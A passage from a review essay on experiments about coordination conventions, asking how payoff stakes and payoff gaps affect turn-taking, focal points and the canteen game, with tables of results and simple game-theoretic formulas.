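Another limit is that Hawkins and Goldstone advertised the four versions on Mechanical Turk in separate batches. If different sorts of people were online at different times, the groups may have differed before they started playing. They report similar drop-out rates in all four versions, which is mildly reassuring. Freire and colleagues later fitted a computer model to these data, but that is not an independent test of the finding.

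### Reaction speed in a continuous prisoner's dilemma

An earlier real-time experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had students play this game in pairs for 60-second periods, with a new partner each period.

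In the continuous version, players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time. Each saw the other's switches almost immediately, and they earned money at a rate that depended on both players' current choices. In another version, the minute was divided into eight equal steps, and players learned their partner's choice only at the end of each step.

If both players cooperated for a full minute, each earned 10 points, while a player who cooperated with a defector earned nothing. Friedman and Oprea varied the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and the payoff when both players defected. The last two columns show the median share of time that both players cooperated, once they had some practice.

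| Defecting against a cooperator | Both defecting | Continuous | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93.1% | 75% |
| 18 | 4 | 89.0% | 50% |
| 14 | 8 | 90.5% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81.1% | 0% |

In this experiment the payoffs mattered little when players could react immediately and a great deal when they had to wait, whereas in Hawkins and Goldstone's experiment they mattered only when players could react. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two experiments measured different things. This one measured time spent cooperating, which is closer to efficiency than to stability, and the payoffs had no effect on efficiency in Hawkins and Goldstone's real-time games.

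Friedman and Oprea's explanation is about how much a player can lose before reacting. Suppose a player cooperates until the partner defects, and then defects too after a delay *τ*, measured as a fraction of the minute. The best reply would have been to defect slightly earlier than the partner. Compared with that, the player misses the extra income from defecting first, and earns nothing for a moment instead of the payoff for mutual defection. If *x* is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and *y* is the payoff when both defect, the loss comes to

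(*x* + *y* − 10) × *τ*

In the continuous game, players took a median of about 0.6 seconds to respond, so *τ* was about 0.01. Even with payoffs of 18 and 8, a player who waited for the partner to defect first would lose only (18 + 8 − 10) × 0.01 = 0.16 points, worth less than a cent. With eight steps, *τ* is 1/8 and the loss is 2 points, or 10 cents, which makes waiting fairly risky. When Friedman and Oprea divided the minute into 60 steps of one second, cooperation came close to the continuous level.

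Fast reactions therefore reduce what a player risks at any moment, so differences in payoffs matter less. Hawkins and Goldstone's players lacked this protection because each round paid out only once, at the end. They could prevent a tie by reacting in time, but they could not undo one, and they lost the whole round's payoff when they tied. This may be why a two-cent difference still affected how real-time pairs organised themselves. Traffic is more like their game than like the continuous prisoner's dilemma in this respect, since drivers cannot undo a collision by reacting quickly afterwards.

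### Games in which players sometimes see each other

Most encounters lie between choosing without seeing the partner's action and watching each other throughout. Unakafov, Schultze and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games*, model this with *v*, the probability that a player sees the partner's choice before making their own. In a simultaneous game, *v* is 0. If both players are equally fast on average, *v* cannot exceed one half, because only one of them can go second in any round.

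A player in such a game can go for the better option unless the other player has visibly done so first, in which case the player gives way. Unakafov and colleagues call this strategy Leader-Follower. It requires no memory of earlier rounds, so it is a form of spontaneous coordination.

Their reasoning also applies to the Battle of the Exes. Suppose the second ex plays Leader-Follower, and the first has to choose without having seen where the second is going. Either the second has seen the first, with probability *v*, or neither has seen the other, with probability 1 − 2*v*. If the first ex goes to the better shop, this earns *a* when the second is watching and gives way, and nothing when neither can see. Going to the worse shop earns *b* either way. So the better shop is at least as good a choice when *v* × *a* ≥ (1 − *v*) × *b*, or

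*v* ≥ *b* / (*a* + *b*)

With payoffs of 2 and 1, Leader-Follower becomes an equilibrium once each player sees the other's choice before choosing in a third of rounds. With payoffs of 4 and 1, a fifth is enough. In this model, a wider payoff gap therefore makes it easier to do without a convention, as long as players have some chance of seeing each other's choices.

Hawkins and Goldstone found the opposite, probably because the model's players choose once and cannot change their minds. The model therefore cannot include a standoff, in which both players see that they are heading for the same place and neither turns. The early peel-off times measured how long these standoffs lasted, and they lasted longer when the gap was wider.

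Unakafov and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread over a billion generations. These strategies could take the previous round into account, and the payoffs stayed the same. When *v* was 0.2, turn-taking was the most common strategy, at 37.5%. Leader-Follower made up 75% of the population when *v* was 0.4 and all of it when *v* was 0.5. This supports the idea that people who can see each other well enough don't need a convention, at least in a population where only payoff determines which strategies survive.

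In *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies*, Moeller, Unakafov and colleagues (2023) seated two players on either side of a transparent touchscreen, so they could see each other's hands and faces. Each round, both players chose between a red and a blue target. If they touched the same colour, the player who preferred that colour got 4 units and the other got 3. If they chose different colours, each got 2 or 1. For human players, a unit was worth 1.5 euro cents. Nobody told them the payoffs, so they had to work them out as they played.

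Of 19 human pairs, 10 took turns, either from one round to the next or in longer blocks. Five settled permanently on one player's favourite colour, and the other four did not coordinate successfully. Understanding the payoffs seems to have mattered, since 14 of the 20 people who had taken turns could explain them in interviews afterwards, compared with only 1 of the other 18. In most turn-taking pairs, whoever moved faster was about as likely to lead the pair to the partner's favourite colour as to their own, which does not fit Leader-Follower.

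None of the nine pairs of macaque monkeys took turns at first. Five pairs settled on a single colour, always the faster monkey's favourite. In the other four, both monkeys kept choosing the same side of the screen. Because the colours changed sides at random, each monkey got its favourite about half the time. The coffee carts described earlier produce the same kind of fairness, although Moeller and colleagues think the monkeys were very unlikely to be aiming for it.

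Two of the monkeys then practised with a human who switched colours about every 20 rounds, and over several sessions they learned to follow. When the researchers put up a barrier that hid the human's hand but not the face, the monkeys went back to choosing their own favourite colours, even though the human kept switching as before. They had been reacting to the hand and had not learned a rule. Later the researchers paired these two monkeys with each other. In one session they alternated in long blocks, and whichever monkey moved first got his favourite colour.

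In the data, that session would look much like human turn-taking. A barrier between the players can distinguish the two, because players who follow a rule should be able to continue without seeing each other. Hawkins and Goldstone never hid the partner from pairs who had already settled into a pattern, so some of the stability they measured could have depended on players continuing to watch each other. The low conflict in later rounds makes this less likely, because players who set off for different circles from the start had chosen before they had any movement to react to.

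More recent work shows that pairs can differ widely even when the payoffs are the same. Lewen, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous dynamics of cooperation and competition in social decision-making*, had 58 pairs collect targets by moving cursors around a shared screen. One kind of target paid 7 cents to whoever got it first. Another required both players to hover over it together and paid 5 cents to one and 2 cents to the other. Some pairs mostly collected targets together, some mostly competed, and others did some of each. Pairs generally kept to their pattern through two 20-minute blocks, though Lewen and colleagues had excluded four pairs whose behaviour changed a lot between the blocks. The payoffs never varied, so something else must have produced these differences. An experiment on stakes therefore needs enough pairs to distinguish the effect of payoffs from this other variation.

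Moeller and colleagues cite the 2016 experiment as evidence that stakes can strongly affect social decisions. They list changing the size and ratio of the rewards in their own game as future work. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Hawkins and Goldstone's payoff effect.

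## What do payoff changes do when players cannot see each other move?

In Hawkins and Goldstone's experiment, pairs who could not see each other move were about as predictable with payoffs of 4 and 1 as with payoffs of 2 and 1. This was a single comparison, and it involved only a few cents. Economists have also run experiments in which players choose without seeing each other, some for much more money.

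In most of these experiments, two players succeed by choosing the same option, whereas the exes have to choose different shops. The incentives are otherwise alike, since the players prefer different ways of coordinating and both lose out if they fail. Because both players have the same options, experimenters can label the options and test whether people treat a label as a focal point. People can't form a convention in a game they play only once, but Lewis thought they could start one from anything that stands out to both of them. It is therefore useful to know whether people get better at using such cues when they have more to lose.

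### A ten-cent gap

In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) first ran unpaid trials in which pairs of people in Chicago tried to choose the same building without communicating. The options were the world-famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. When a match on either building was worth 100 to both players, 90% chose the Sears Tower. When a match on the Sears Tower was instead worth 101 to one player, and a match on the AT&T Building was worth 101 to the other, only about 60% chose the Sears Tower. The chance that two players would match fell from 82% to 52%, little better than if they had tossed coins.

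They then played for real money, with the labels X and Y. When the payoffs were unequal, player 2 got the larger one if both chose X, and player 1 got it if both chose Y. The choice rates below come from *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2013), a survey of how people reason about unfamiliar games. The last column is calculated from these rates.

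| Payoffs for matching | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A gap of ten cents made players match less often than if they had chosen at random, because most chose the option their partner preferred. Player 1s mostly chose X, and player 2s mostly chose Y. When the gap was a dollar or more, most players chose their own favourite instead, which also led to mismatches.

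As in Hawkins and Goldstone's experiment, the payoff gap and the pair's loss from failure rose together, but here we can tell which one lowered the matching rate. Changing the payoffs from $5 each to $5 and $5.10 raised the pair's loss by only 1%, from $10 to $10.10, yet the matching rate fell by 26 percentage points, so the gap must have been responsible.

### Thirty times the money

In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tested whether people give more attention to the label when they play for larger sums. They recruited 288 students at the University of East Anglia and assigned 48 to each of six versions of the game. Each student played once, choosing between two slips of paper labelled A and B, with the payoffs written on them, and putting one in an envelope. Partners who had chosen the same slip got the payoffs on it, and those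 who had chosen different slips got only their £2 attendance fee.

Parravano and Poulsen expected A to stand out because it is the first letter of the alphabet. Each percentage is the chance that two randomly chosen partners matched.

| Size of payoffs | Equal payoffs | Unequal payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Low (£0.50 each, or £0.50 and £0.60) | 74.6% | 49.7% |
| Medium (£5 each, or £5 and £6) | 71.6% | 50.0% |
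| High (£15 each, or £15 and £18) | 95.8% | 49.7% |

With equal payoffs, the players had no conflict over which letter to choose, so multiplying the payoffs raised only the cost of failure. The result at £15 is the most direct support so far for the idea that people coordinate better when failure costs them more, although the players used an existing cue and did not have to build a convention.

The support depends on the choices of a few people. The number choosing A was 41 out of 48 at £0.50, 40 at £5 and 47 at £15, so it barely changed when the payoffs rose tenfold, then rose by seven when they tripled. People may think harder only above some threshold, but two steps are too few to establish that. Parravano and Poulsen also ran the low-payoff sessions in November 2014, more than a year after the others, so the students may have differed in other ways.

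With unequal payoffs, even £15 and £18 for a single choice did not help players coordinate. Neither letter was more popular in either role, and pairs matched about as often as they would have by tossing coins. Raising the stakes also widened the absolute gap between the payoffs, from 10p to £1 to £3, which could have cancelled out a benefit from the larger sums. A referee suggested comparing £5 and £6 with £15 and £16, which Parravano and Poulsen left for future work. That comparison would keep the gap at £1 but lower the ratio of the payoffs from 1.2 to about 1.07. If coordination improved, we would not know whether the larger loss from failing to match or the milder conflict of interest had caused it.

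### Level-k thinking and team reasoning

Two theories might explain why a small inequality has such a large effect. One is the level-k model, in which people reason only a step or two ahead, starting from a simple guess about what an unthinking player would do. A level-1 player chooses the best response to that guess, and a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 player.

Suppose the guess is that an unthinking player goes for their own favourite with probability *p*, a little over one half. Let *h* be the higher payoff and *l* the lower one. For a level-1 player, giving way earns *l* × *p* on average, because it succeeds when the partner goes for their favourite. Holding out earns *h* × (1 − *p*). So level-1 players give way if

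*p* > *h* / (*h* + *l*)

The right-hand side is also the probability of choosing the better option in the mixed equilibrium. It is 0.505 with payoffs of $5 and $5.10, 0.545 with $5 and $6, and 0.667 with $5 and $10. For example, if *p* is 0.52, level-1 players give way when the gap is ten cents and hold out when it is a dollar, which reproduces the reversal in the choice rates.

It also explains why the pairs match so rarely. Two level-1 players never match, because they both give way or both hold out. Level-2 players do the opposite of level-1 players, so a match requires one of each. If 70% of people are level-1 and 30% are level-2, pairs match 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time.

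Multiplying both payoffs by the same number leaves *h* / (*h* + *l*) unchanged, so the model predicts no effect of scale. That fits Parravano and Poulsen's results for unequal payoffs. When payoffs are equal, the unthinking player favours A, and everyone who reasons about that player also chooses A. The model therefore predicts nearly perfect coordination at every scale, but coordination was not nearly perfect at £0.50 or £5.

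The other theory is team reasoning, in which each player looks for the rule that would be best for both if both followed it. It resembles the virtual bargaining that Chater and colleagues propose. A team reasoner in any of these games would notice that the label is the only thing both players can use, and would choose A. This fits the equal-payoff games fairly well, especially if we assume that people try harder to reason this way when they would lose more by failing. But then they should also try harder when payoffs are unequal, because a player who gets £15 instead of £18 is still far better off than one who gets nothing.

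Perhaps people switch from one kind of thinking to the other. Parravano and Poulsen suggest that unequal payoffs either stop players from noticing the label or make them doubt that their partner will act on it. Either effect would limit how much high stakes can help players coordinate. Someone with £15 at risk has good reason to look for a cue, but following it helps only if the partner follows it too.

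### Describing failure as a loss

A driver who fails to coordinate loses something they already had, but these students only missed out on a gain. People often dislike losing a sum more than they like gaining the same sum, a tendency known as loss aversion. In *Coordination and focality under gain-loss framing*, Poulsen and Saral (2018) therefore expected players to coordinate better if failure felt like a loss.

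Poulsen and Saral gave each student a voucher at the start, worth £10 in the low-stakes version and £30 in the high-stakes one. Students lost half of the voucher if they matched and all of it if they did not. They therefore ended up with the same amounts as in the earlier equal-payoff games, which were £5 or £15 for matching and nothing otherwise. Poulsen and Saral used the results of those earlier games for comparison.

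| Payoff for matching | Described as a gain | Described as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| £5 | 71.6% | 66.9% |
| £15 | 95.8% | 73.5% |

Coordination fell at both £5 and £15, but only the fall at £15 was statistically significant. When the payoffs were losses, raising the stakes from £5 to £15 had no significant effect on how many people chose A.

In a questionnaire afterwards, students in the loss version more often said they had chosen at random (37% against 12.5% at £5, and 27% against 15% at £15). At £15, the share who mentioned that A stood out fell from 48% to 27%. The prospect of a loss may have distracted them from the label. But these reports are only a rough guide, since 83% of the people who said they had chosen at random had chosen A.

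Nobody in this experiment could leave with less money than they came with, and losing part of a voucher received minutes earlier is very different from wrecking one's car. The gain and loss sessions also took place at different times. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that fining players for failing to coordinate will make them coordinate better. The design suggested earlier for separating the cost of failure from the payoff gap uses such fines.

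### Widening the gap over repeated rounds

Players who meet repeatedly can also resolve a conflict by taking turns. *Compromise or Alternation?* (2026) reports an experiment with 96 students at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Partners chose among three options without seeing each other's choice, and earned nothing unless they matched. One option favoured the first player, another favoured the second, and the third was a compromise that paid both players 100 tokens.

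The researchers compared payoffs of 250 and 50, 220 and 80, and 180 and 120 for the two unequal options. Each set adds up to 300, so the gap changed while the most a pair could earn stayed the same, an advantage that Hawkins and Goldstone's payoffs lacked. The amounts were small, however, since 300 tokens were worth 0.75 yuan.

Each student played 20 practice rounds and then three paid phases of 20 rounds, with a new partner in each phase.

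| Payoffs | Rounds with a match | Matches on the compromise | Matches on an unequal option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250, 50 | 87.4% | 11.6% | 75.8% |
| 220, 80 | 90.9% | 9.6% | 81.3% |
| 180, 120 | 89.4% | 1.9% | 87.6% |

Pairs matched least often when the gap between the two payoffs was widest, but the differences were small. If players had ignored the compromise and randomised as in the one-shot mixed equilibrium, they would have matched in 48% of rounds with payoffs of 180 and 120 and in 28% with payoffs of 250 and 50. Repetition removed nearly all of this predicted difference.

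The remaining difference is also less certain than the paper suggests. The reported p-values are consistent with a test that counts every round twice, once for each member of the pair. If each round counts once, the difference between the widest and narrowest gaps is no longer statistically significant (p is about 0.16). Even this second test assumes that rounds played by the same pair are independent, although a pair that is taking turns will match repeatedly.

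Pairs used the compromise much more often when the gap was wide. But the value of the compromise relative to giving way also changed, so the gap was not the only cause. With the two wider gaps, a player who gave way got 50 or 80 tokens, less than the 100 from the compromise. With the narrowest gap, giving way gave a player 120, so the compromise was worse for both players than either unequal option.

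The compromise may also have reduced turn-taking. *Compromise and coordination* (He and Wu, 2020), whose design the Tsinghua experiment extended, found that a compromise option deterred fixed partners from learning to take turns, although doing so would have earned them more. In the Tsinghua experiment, players who took turns averaged 150 tokens a round, compared with 100 for players who compromised. *Normative conflict and history dependence* found that players coordinated less than half the time when the equal outcome was not the most efficient one. The Tsinghua pairs coordinated much more often, perhaps because they could take turns, which was both equal and efficient.

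### Does a wider gap speed up turn-taking?

Turn-taking was the most common strategy with all three sets of payoffs. In the first paid phase, the pairs that took turns started soonest with payoffs of 180 and 120, later with 250 and 50, and latest with 220 and 80. By the second phase these differences were no longer significant, because pairs with wide gaps between the payoffs had become faster. Pairs with payoffs of 250 and 50 started taking turns significantly sooner in each phase than in the one before, while the starting time did not change for pairs with 180 and 120.

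The slow start fits Lau and Mui's model, in which more conflict delays the first success, but the model does not explain why the middle gap was the slowest. *Compromise or Alternation?* suggests that a gap of 140 was too wide for players to accept easily but too narrow to motivate them to take turns. That explanation would fit almost any result in which the middle gap was the slowest, and it would have to be tested in a different experiment.

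These averages include only the pairs that took turns. How many pairs did so is less clear, because the paper contradicts itself. In the main text, fewer pairs took turns with payoffs of 250 and 50 than with 220 and 80 (p = 0.04), but Result 3, which summarises the same finding, states the reverse. The main text is more likely to be correct. Pairs with payoffs of 250 and 50 matched less often on the unequal options, and since pairs rarely settled on one player's favourite with either set of payoffs, nearly all lasting coordination on those options must have come from turn-taking. The paper also concludes that a wide payoff gap reduces turn-taking, which contradicts Result 3.

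Pairs in which both players had alternated with earlier partners were more likely to take turns than pairs in which neither had. This suggests that people can bring the idea of turn-taking to a new partner, even though they must still settle who goes first, which bears on Hawkins and Goldstone's doubt about whether turn-taking could work among strangers. Alternatively, some people may simply be better at taking turns and have succeeded in every phase.

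With payoffs of 180 and 120, some pairs settled on one player's favourite and stayed there, or switched to the other player's favourite about halfway through. Pairs with wider gaps rarely did this. A player who always gives way can accept 120 tokens more easily than 50. These arrangements are as predictable as turn-taking, so the narrower gap changed the kind of convention but did not necessarily make conventions rarer.

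Hawkins and Goldstone found the reverse among pairs who could not see each other move: one-sided results went with the wider payoff gap. The compromise option in the Tsinghua game may explain the difference. A student tired of getting 50 tokens could propose a fair alternative by choosing that option, while a player at the worse coffee shop in Hawkins and Goldstone's game had no third option.

### Turn-taking when giving way costs something

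In *Turn-Taking in Finitely Repeated Symmetric Games*, Sibly, Tisdell and Evans (2015) also widened the gap between the two players' payoffs while keeping their total the same. Sixteen pairs of students played each version for 30 rounds. If one player went for the better share and the other gave way, they got 20 and 10 respectively in the low-conflict version, and 29 and 1 in the high-conflict version. If both gave way, they got nothing.

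But if both players went for the better share, each got 11. A player who gave way to a determined partner got only 10 or 1, so in a single round a selfish player should never give way. Strictly speaking, this is not a coordination game. Pairs still had a reason to cooperate over many rounds, because players who took turns averaged 15 a round.

Without communication, 11 of the 16 low-conflict pairs and 9 of the 16 high-conflict pairs took turns, which was not a significant difference. In a third version, with payoffs of 20 and 10 but nothing when both players held out, 10 pairs took turns. So neither a much wider gap between the payoffs nor a lower payoff when both players held out clearly affected whether pairs adopted the turn-taking convention.

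The payoff gap may have affected how well pairs kept to turn-taking. Four of the 11 low-conflict pairs interrupted it, six times in all, and each time the player responsible benefited by holding out when it was the partner's turn to have the better share. Only one of the nine high-conflict pairs interrupted it, apparently by mistake, even though high-conflict players had more to gain from cheating. Holding out of turn raised their payoff from 1 to 11, compared with 10 to 11 for low-conflict players.

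Sibly and colleagues suggest that players were more careful when they stood to lose more by breaking the pattern. A cheated partner did lose more in the high-conflict version, getting 11 instead of 29, and so may have been more likely to retaliate. This resembles Hawkins and Goldstone's real-time result, where pairs with the wider gap were more stable, though four pairs against one is only a hint.

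Allowing players to talk made a much bigger difference. When pairs could exchange messages, all 32 pairs in the low- and high-conflict versions took turns, as did 15 of the 16 in the third. In a further experiment, students played the high-conflict version with five partners in succession. With each partner, all 16 pairs took turns if they could communicate, compared with 8 to 10 of the 16 if they could not. In most pairs that failed without messages, one player had tried to start alternating and the other had resisted. Messages apparently overcame that resistance without changing the payoffs.

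### Raising the stakes gradually

The experiments so far kept the payoffs constant throughout a game. In the earlier experiment with groups of four, from *One Step at a Time*, Ye and colleagues also raised the stake for some groups as they gained experience. They recruited 256 people in Beijing. In every period, each member had 20 points and could contribute either that period's stake, *S*, or nothing. If all four contributed, each finished the period with 20 + *S* points. Otherwise, contributors finished with 20 − *S*, and the others kept their 20.

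All members earned the same amount when they succeeded, so a higher stake did not create a payoff gap between them. It raised both the reward for success and the contributor's loss from failure. Eighteen groups followed each of three paths over 12 periods.

| Path | Stake in periods 1–6 | Stake in periods 7–12 | Groups succeeding in period 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 14 | 14 | 16.7% |
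| Low, then a jump | 2 | 14 | 33.3% |
| Gradual increase | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 14 | 61.1% |

In the last six periods every group faced the same stake, so only their experience can explain the difference.

Over 90% of players contributed in the first period when the stake *S* was 2, but only about 60% did when it was 14. The size of the stake should not matter to a player who cares only about average earnings. If the player thinks the other three will all contribute with probability *q*, contributing gains *S* with probability *q* and loses *S* otherwise, so it is worthwhile whenever *q* is above one half, whether *S* is 2 or 14. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that people expect others to be more reluctant to risk a large sum, so they become more reluctant themselves.

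In a group of four, small differences in each member's willingness to contribute greatly affect how often all four do. If each member contributes with probability 0.9, all four contribute 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. With a probability of 0.6, they do so only 13% of the time. Groups' success rates in the first period were close to these.

A sudden increase in the stake made groups fail for the same reason. When the stake jumped from 2 to 14, the share of people contributing fell by about 15 percentage points, but the share of groups that succeeded fell by about 40 points, because one person withdrawing was enough to make a group fail. Groups whose stake rose gradually had just succeeded at 12, so they had little reason to expect anyone to withdraw at 14.

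People from the gradual path lost their confidence soon after they changed partners. After period 12, the researchers shuffled everyone into new groups and kept the stake high. In the first period after the shuffle, 86% of people from the gradual path contributed, compared with 74% of the others. Many found that their new partners did not contribute, and by the next period they were no more willing to contribute than anyone else. In Lewis's terms, they still knew the regularity but could no longer expect other people to conform to it.

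### What each experiment varied

These experiments used "stakes" in different senses, and the difference accounts for much of the apparent disagreement among them.

| Experiment | Loss from failure | Payoff gap | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parravano and Poulsen, equal payoffs | Rose from £1 to £30 per pair | None | Better coordination, at the highest stake only |
| Parravano and Poulsen, unequal payoffs | Rose from £1.10 to £33 per pair | Rose from £0.10 to £3 | None |
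| Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich | Rose from $10 to at most $15 per pair | Rose from nothing to at most $5 | Worse coordination |
| Poulsen and Saral | Same money, described as a loss | None | Worse coordination at £15 |
| *Compromise or Alternation?* | Fixed at 300 tokens per pair | Rose from 60 to 200 tokens | More compromise, slower turn-taking at first |
| Sibly and colleagues, low and high conflict | Fixed at 8 per pair if both held out | Rose from 10 to 28 | Little change in turn-taking, perhaps fewer interruptions |
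| *One Step at a Time* | Rose from 2 to 14 points per contributor | None | Better coordination if the rise was gradual |

A greater loss from failure helped strangers use an obvious label to coordinate, but not when their interests differed even slightly. In the groups of four, where each person could play safe by contributing nothing, a high initial stake made coordination less likely.

A wider payoff gap made it harder for people to coordinate at first, but repetition largely made up for this. Two repeated experiments widened the gap while holding the pair's total payoff constant, and neither gives good evidence that this led more pairs to take turns. So if the wider gap made Hawkins and Goldstone's real-time pairs more stable, it probably worked through something that players lack when they cannot see each other move. These players learn from a tie only that both went for the better place,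 while players who can see each other also learn from a standoff how long the other is prepared to hold out.

None of the repeated experiments increased the pair's loss from failing to coordinate while keeping the gap between their payoffs constant, as comparing payoffs of 2 and 1 with payoffs of 3 and 2 would do. The comparison between roads and markets depends on how a larger loss affects the growth of a convention between two people, and that effect therefore remains untested even in the simplest blind version of the game.

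## When do high stakes fail to produce a convention, or lead people to break one?

In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) tested people in a game where players lost a lot of money whenever they failed to coordinate. The game had a safe rule, but very few players found it, even though they should have settled on it if high stakes push people towards conventions.

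### The canteen game

Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, the best outcome is to meet in the canteen for coffee. If either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go straight to their offices. They cannot talk beforehand, and the worst outcome is for one to go to the canteen and the other to the office.

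Bolander and colleagues recruited 680 people on Mechanical Turk to play in pairs for up to ten rounds. Each player began with a $10 bonus and lost some of it every round. The amount depended on both players' choices and on how certain the player claimed to be that their partner would make the same choice. A player who claimed to be very certain lost 1 cent if both went to the canteen, 2 cents if both went to their offices, and $9.21 if they chose differently. A player who claimed to be very uncertain lost only $1.39 if they chose differently, but lost 69 cents even if both went to the canteen. The game ended as soon as either player ran out of money.

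Always going to the office is the safe rule. Over ten rounds it costs a confident player 20 cents and leaves $9.80. The rule means skipping coffee even if you arrive at 8:10, absurd as that seems, because the argument works backwards from nine o'clock. If you arrive at 8:50, your colleague may have arrived at 9:00 and gone to the office, so the canteen is too risky. If you arrive at 8:40, your colleague may have arrived at 8:50, reasoned this way and gone to the office. The same applies at 8:30, and so on back to 8:10.

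Most players instead went to the canteen if they were early enough and to the office otherwise. No cut-off is safe, even if both players use the same one. A player who arrives just early enough for the canteen may have a colleague who arrives ten minutes later and goes to the office. Wherever the players put the cut-off, 2 of the 12 possible pairs of arrival times produce a mismatch, so they fail in a sixth of rounds.

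The players lost an average of $1.59 per round, about 80 times what they would have lost by following the safe rule. Only 46 of the 340 pairs (14%) completed ten rounds with money left, and the average bonus was $2.36. Experience hardly helped, as people who arrived at 8:50 chose the canteen about half the time in both early and late rounds. Two classes of Danish students, who played up to 30 rounds for imaginary money, lost less per round but also relied on cut-offs.

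Afterwards, Bolander and colleagues asked the players which arrival time would have been safe for going to the canteen if they could have agreed on one in advance. Fewer than 4% correctly answered that no time was safe.

### Why did the safe rule not spread?

The losses were large enough to justify the office rule. Compared with both players going to their offices, a shared coffee gained a confident player 1 cent and a mismatch lost $9.19, or 919 times as much. A cut-off just before 9:00 produces an average of four shared coffees for every mismatch, so the office rule is better whenever a mismatch loses more than four times what a coffee gains.

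The rule was hard to establish because a player who worked it out could not safely adopt it alone. Going to the office at 8:30 leads to a mismatch if the colleague goes to the canteen. The penalty for a mismatch made the rule valuable, but it also made the rule risky to try first. In the earlier comparison, *K* rose along with *L*.

Players may also have thought they already had a safe arrangement. Someone who arrives at 8:30 knows that both colleagues arrived before 9:00, and knows that the other knows it too. But the other may have arrived at 8:40, and would then have to consider that their partner might have arrived at 8:50 and be unable to rule out that they themselves arrived at 9:00. However early the players arrive, enough steps of this reasoning lead to a possible 9:00 arrival, so they never have the common knowledge that Lewis required for a convention. When Bolander and colleagues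 asked about an arrival at 8:10, 89% of participants said it was common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00, though some may have meant "common knowledge" in the everyday sense.

A short conversation before the first round might have solved the problem, as messages did for nearly every pair in Sibly and colleagues' turn-taking experiment. Two players who agree to always go to the office don't need to know each other's arrival times.

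The canteen game shows that a high penalty for failure is not enough to produce a safe convention. It cannot show whether a higher penalty makes a safe convention more or less likely, because every group faced the same penalties. Comparing penalties below and above the four-to-one threshold would test this, since players who respond to the penalty for failure should favour the office rule only above the threshold.

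### Imagining what the other person would agree to

High stakes may give people a reason to break even a good rule. One account of when they do so relies on virtual bargaining, the imagined negotiation that Chater and colleagues use to explain tacit agreements. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the basic idea with a game in which two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, the first gets 10 and the second gets 9. If both choose B, the first gets 1 and the second gets 11. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, but the first player would never accept B in a negotiation. If both players realise this, they choose A without having to negotiate.

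Theorists often use the Nash bargaining solution to predict the result of a bargain. They multiply the two parties' gains over what each would get with no agreement, and choose the option with the largest product. In the example, A scores 10 × 9 = 90 and B scores 1 × 11 = 11.

The division that maximizes the product of people's gains does not always maximize their total. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues imagine dividing ten tokens between two people, one of whom values each token at $1 and the other at $2. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person gets nothing and would refuse. Giving each person five tokens yields gains of $5 and $10, which have a smaller total but the largest product.

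The same calculation applies to the Battle of the Exes. With payoffs of 4 and 1, always giving one ex the better coffee scores 4 × 1 = 4. Taking turns gives each an average of 2.5, which scores 6.25. With payoffs of 2 and 1, the scores are 2 and 2.25. An imagined bargain therefore favours taking turns in both games, and more strongly when the payoff gap is wider. The calculation does not settle who goes first, because the score is the same either way.

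### Why high stakes might favour fuller reasoning

*Resource-rational contractualism* extends this idea to moral judgment. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would discuss each case and reach an agreement, but people rarely have time. They can save effort by imagining the discussion, reusing an earlier agreement, or agreeing on terms that cover many cases, such as a rule about which actions to allow. Applying a familiar rule takes the least effort but can give poor results in cases the rule was not designed for.

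Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, express the choice between these methods as a formula. A decision-maker should pick the method with the highest value of

expected mutual benefit − cost of using the method

where mutual benefit is the product of everyone's gains, as in the Nash bargaining solution. A costly method is worthwhile if it improves the expected agreement by more than the extra effort costs.

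*Resource-rational contractualism* predicts that people will think harder when a case is unusual or the stakes are high. A familiar rule is more likely to give a poor answer in an unusual case, and a poor answer does more damage when the stakes are high. The paper adds that people may question a rule when they expect to profit from renegotiating it. The prediction about high stakes appears to contradict Hawkins and Goldstone, who expect high stakes to make people rely more on conventions.

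The paper's example of the Covid pandemic suggests that the relationship is less simple, because a new and dangerous situation led to blanket rules before it led to case-by-case reasoning. At first, many people followed broad rules such as isolating completely. Later, people made exceptions, such as meeting a small, fixed group of others or going without masks outdoors. Levine, Chater and their co-authors regard the early rules as a rough first attempt at mutual benefit, which people refined as they learned where the rules worked badly.

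The theory may also give too much weight to effort. A commentary on it, *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), argues that computational capacity alone does not determine which moral process people use.

### A million dollars to paint a neighbour's house

*When rules are over-ruled* tested whether people judge exceptions by imagining an agreement. In the first study, 360 people read about Hank, whom a wealthy stranger asks to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the mailbox blue, breaking all the windows or demolishing the house. The stranger either offered Hank $100, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million, or threatened to kill Hank's son if he refused. Each participant judged ten requests, all with the same offer or threat. A separate group of 100 people estimated how much compensation an owner would demand for each kind of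 damage.

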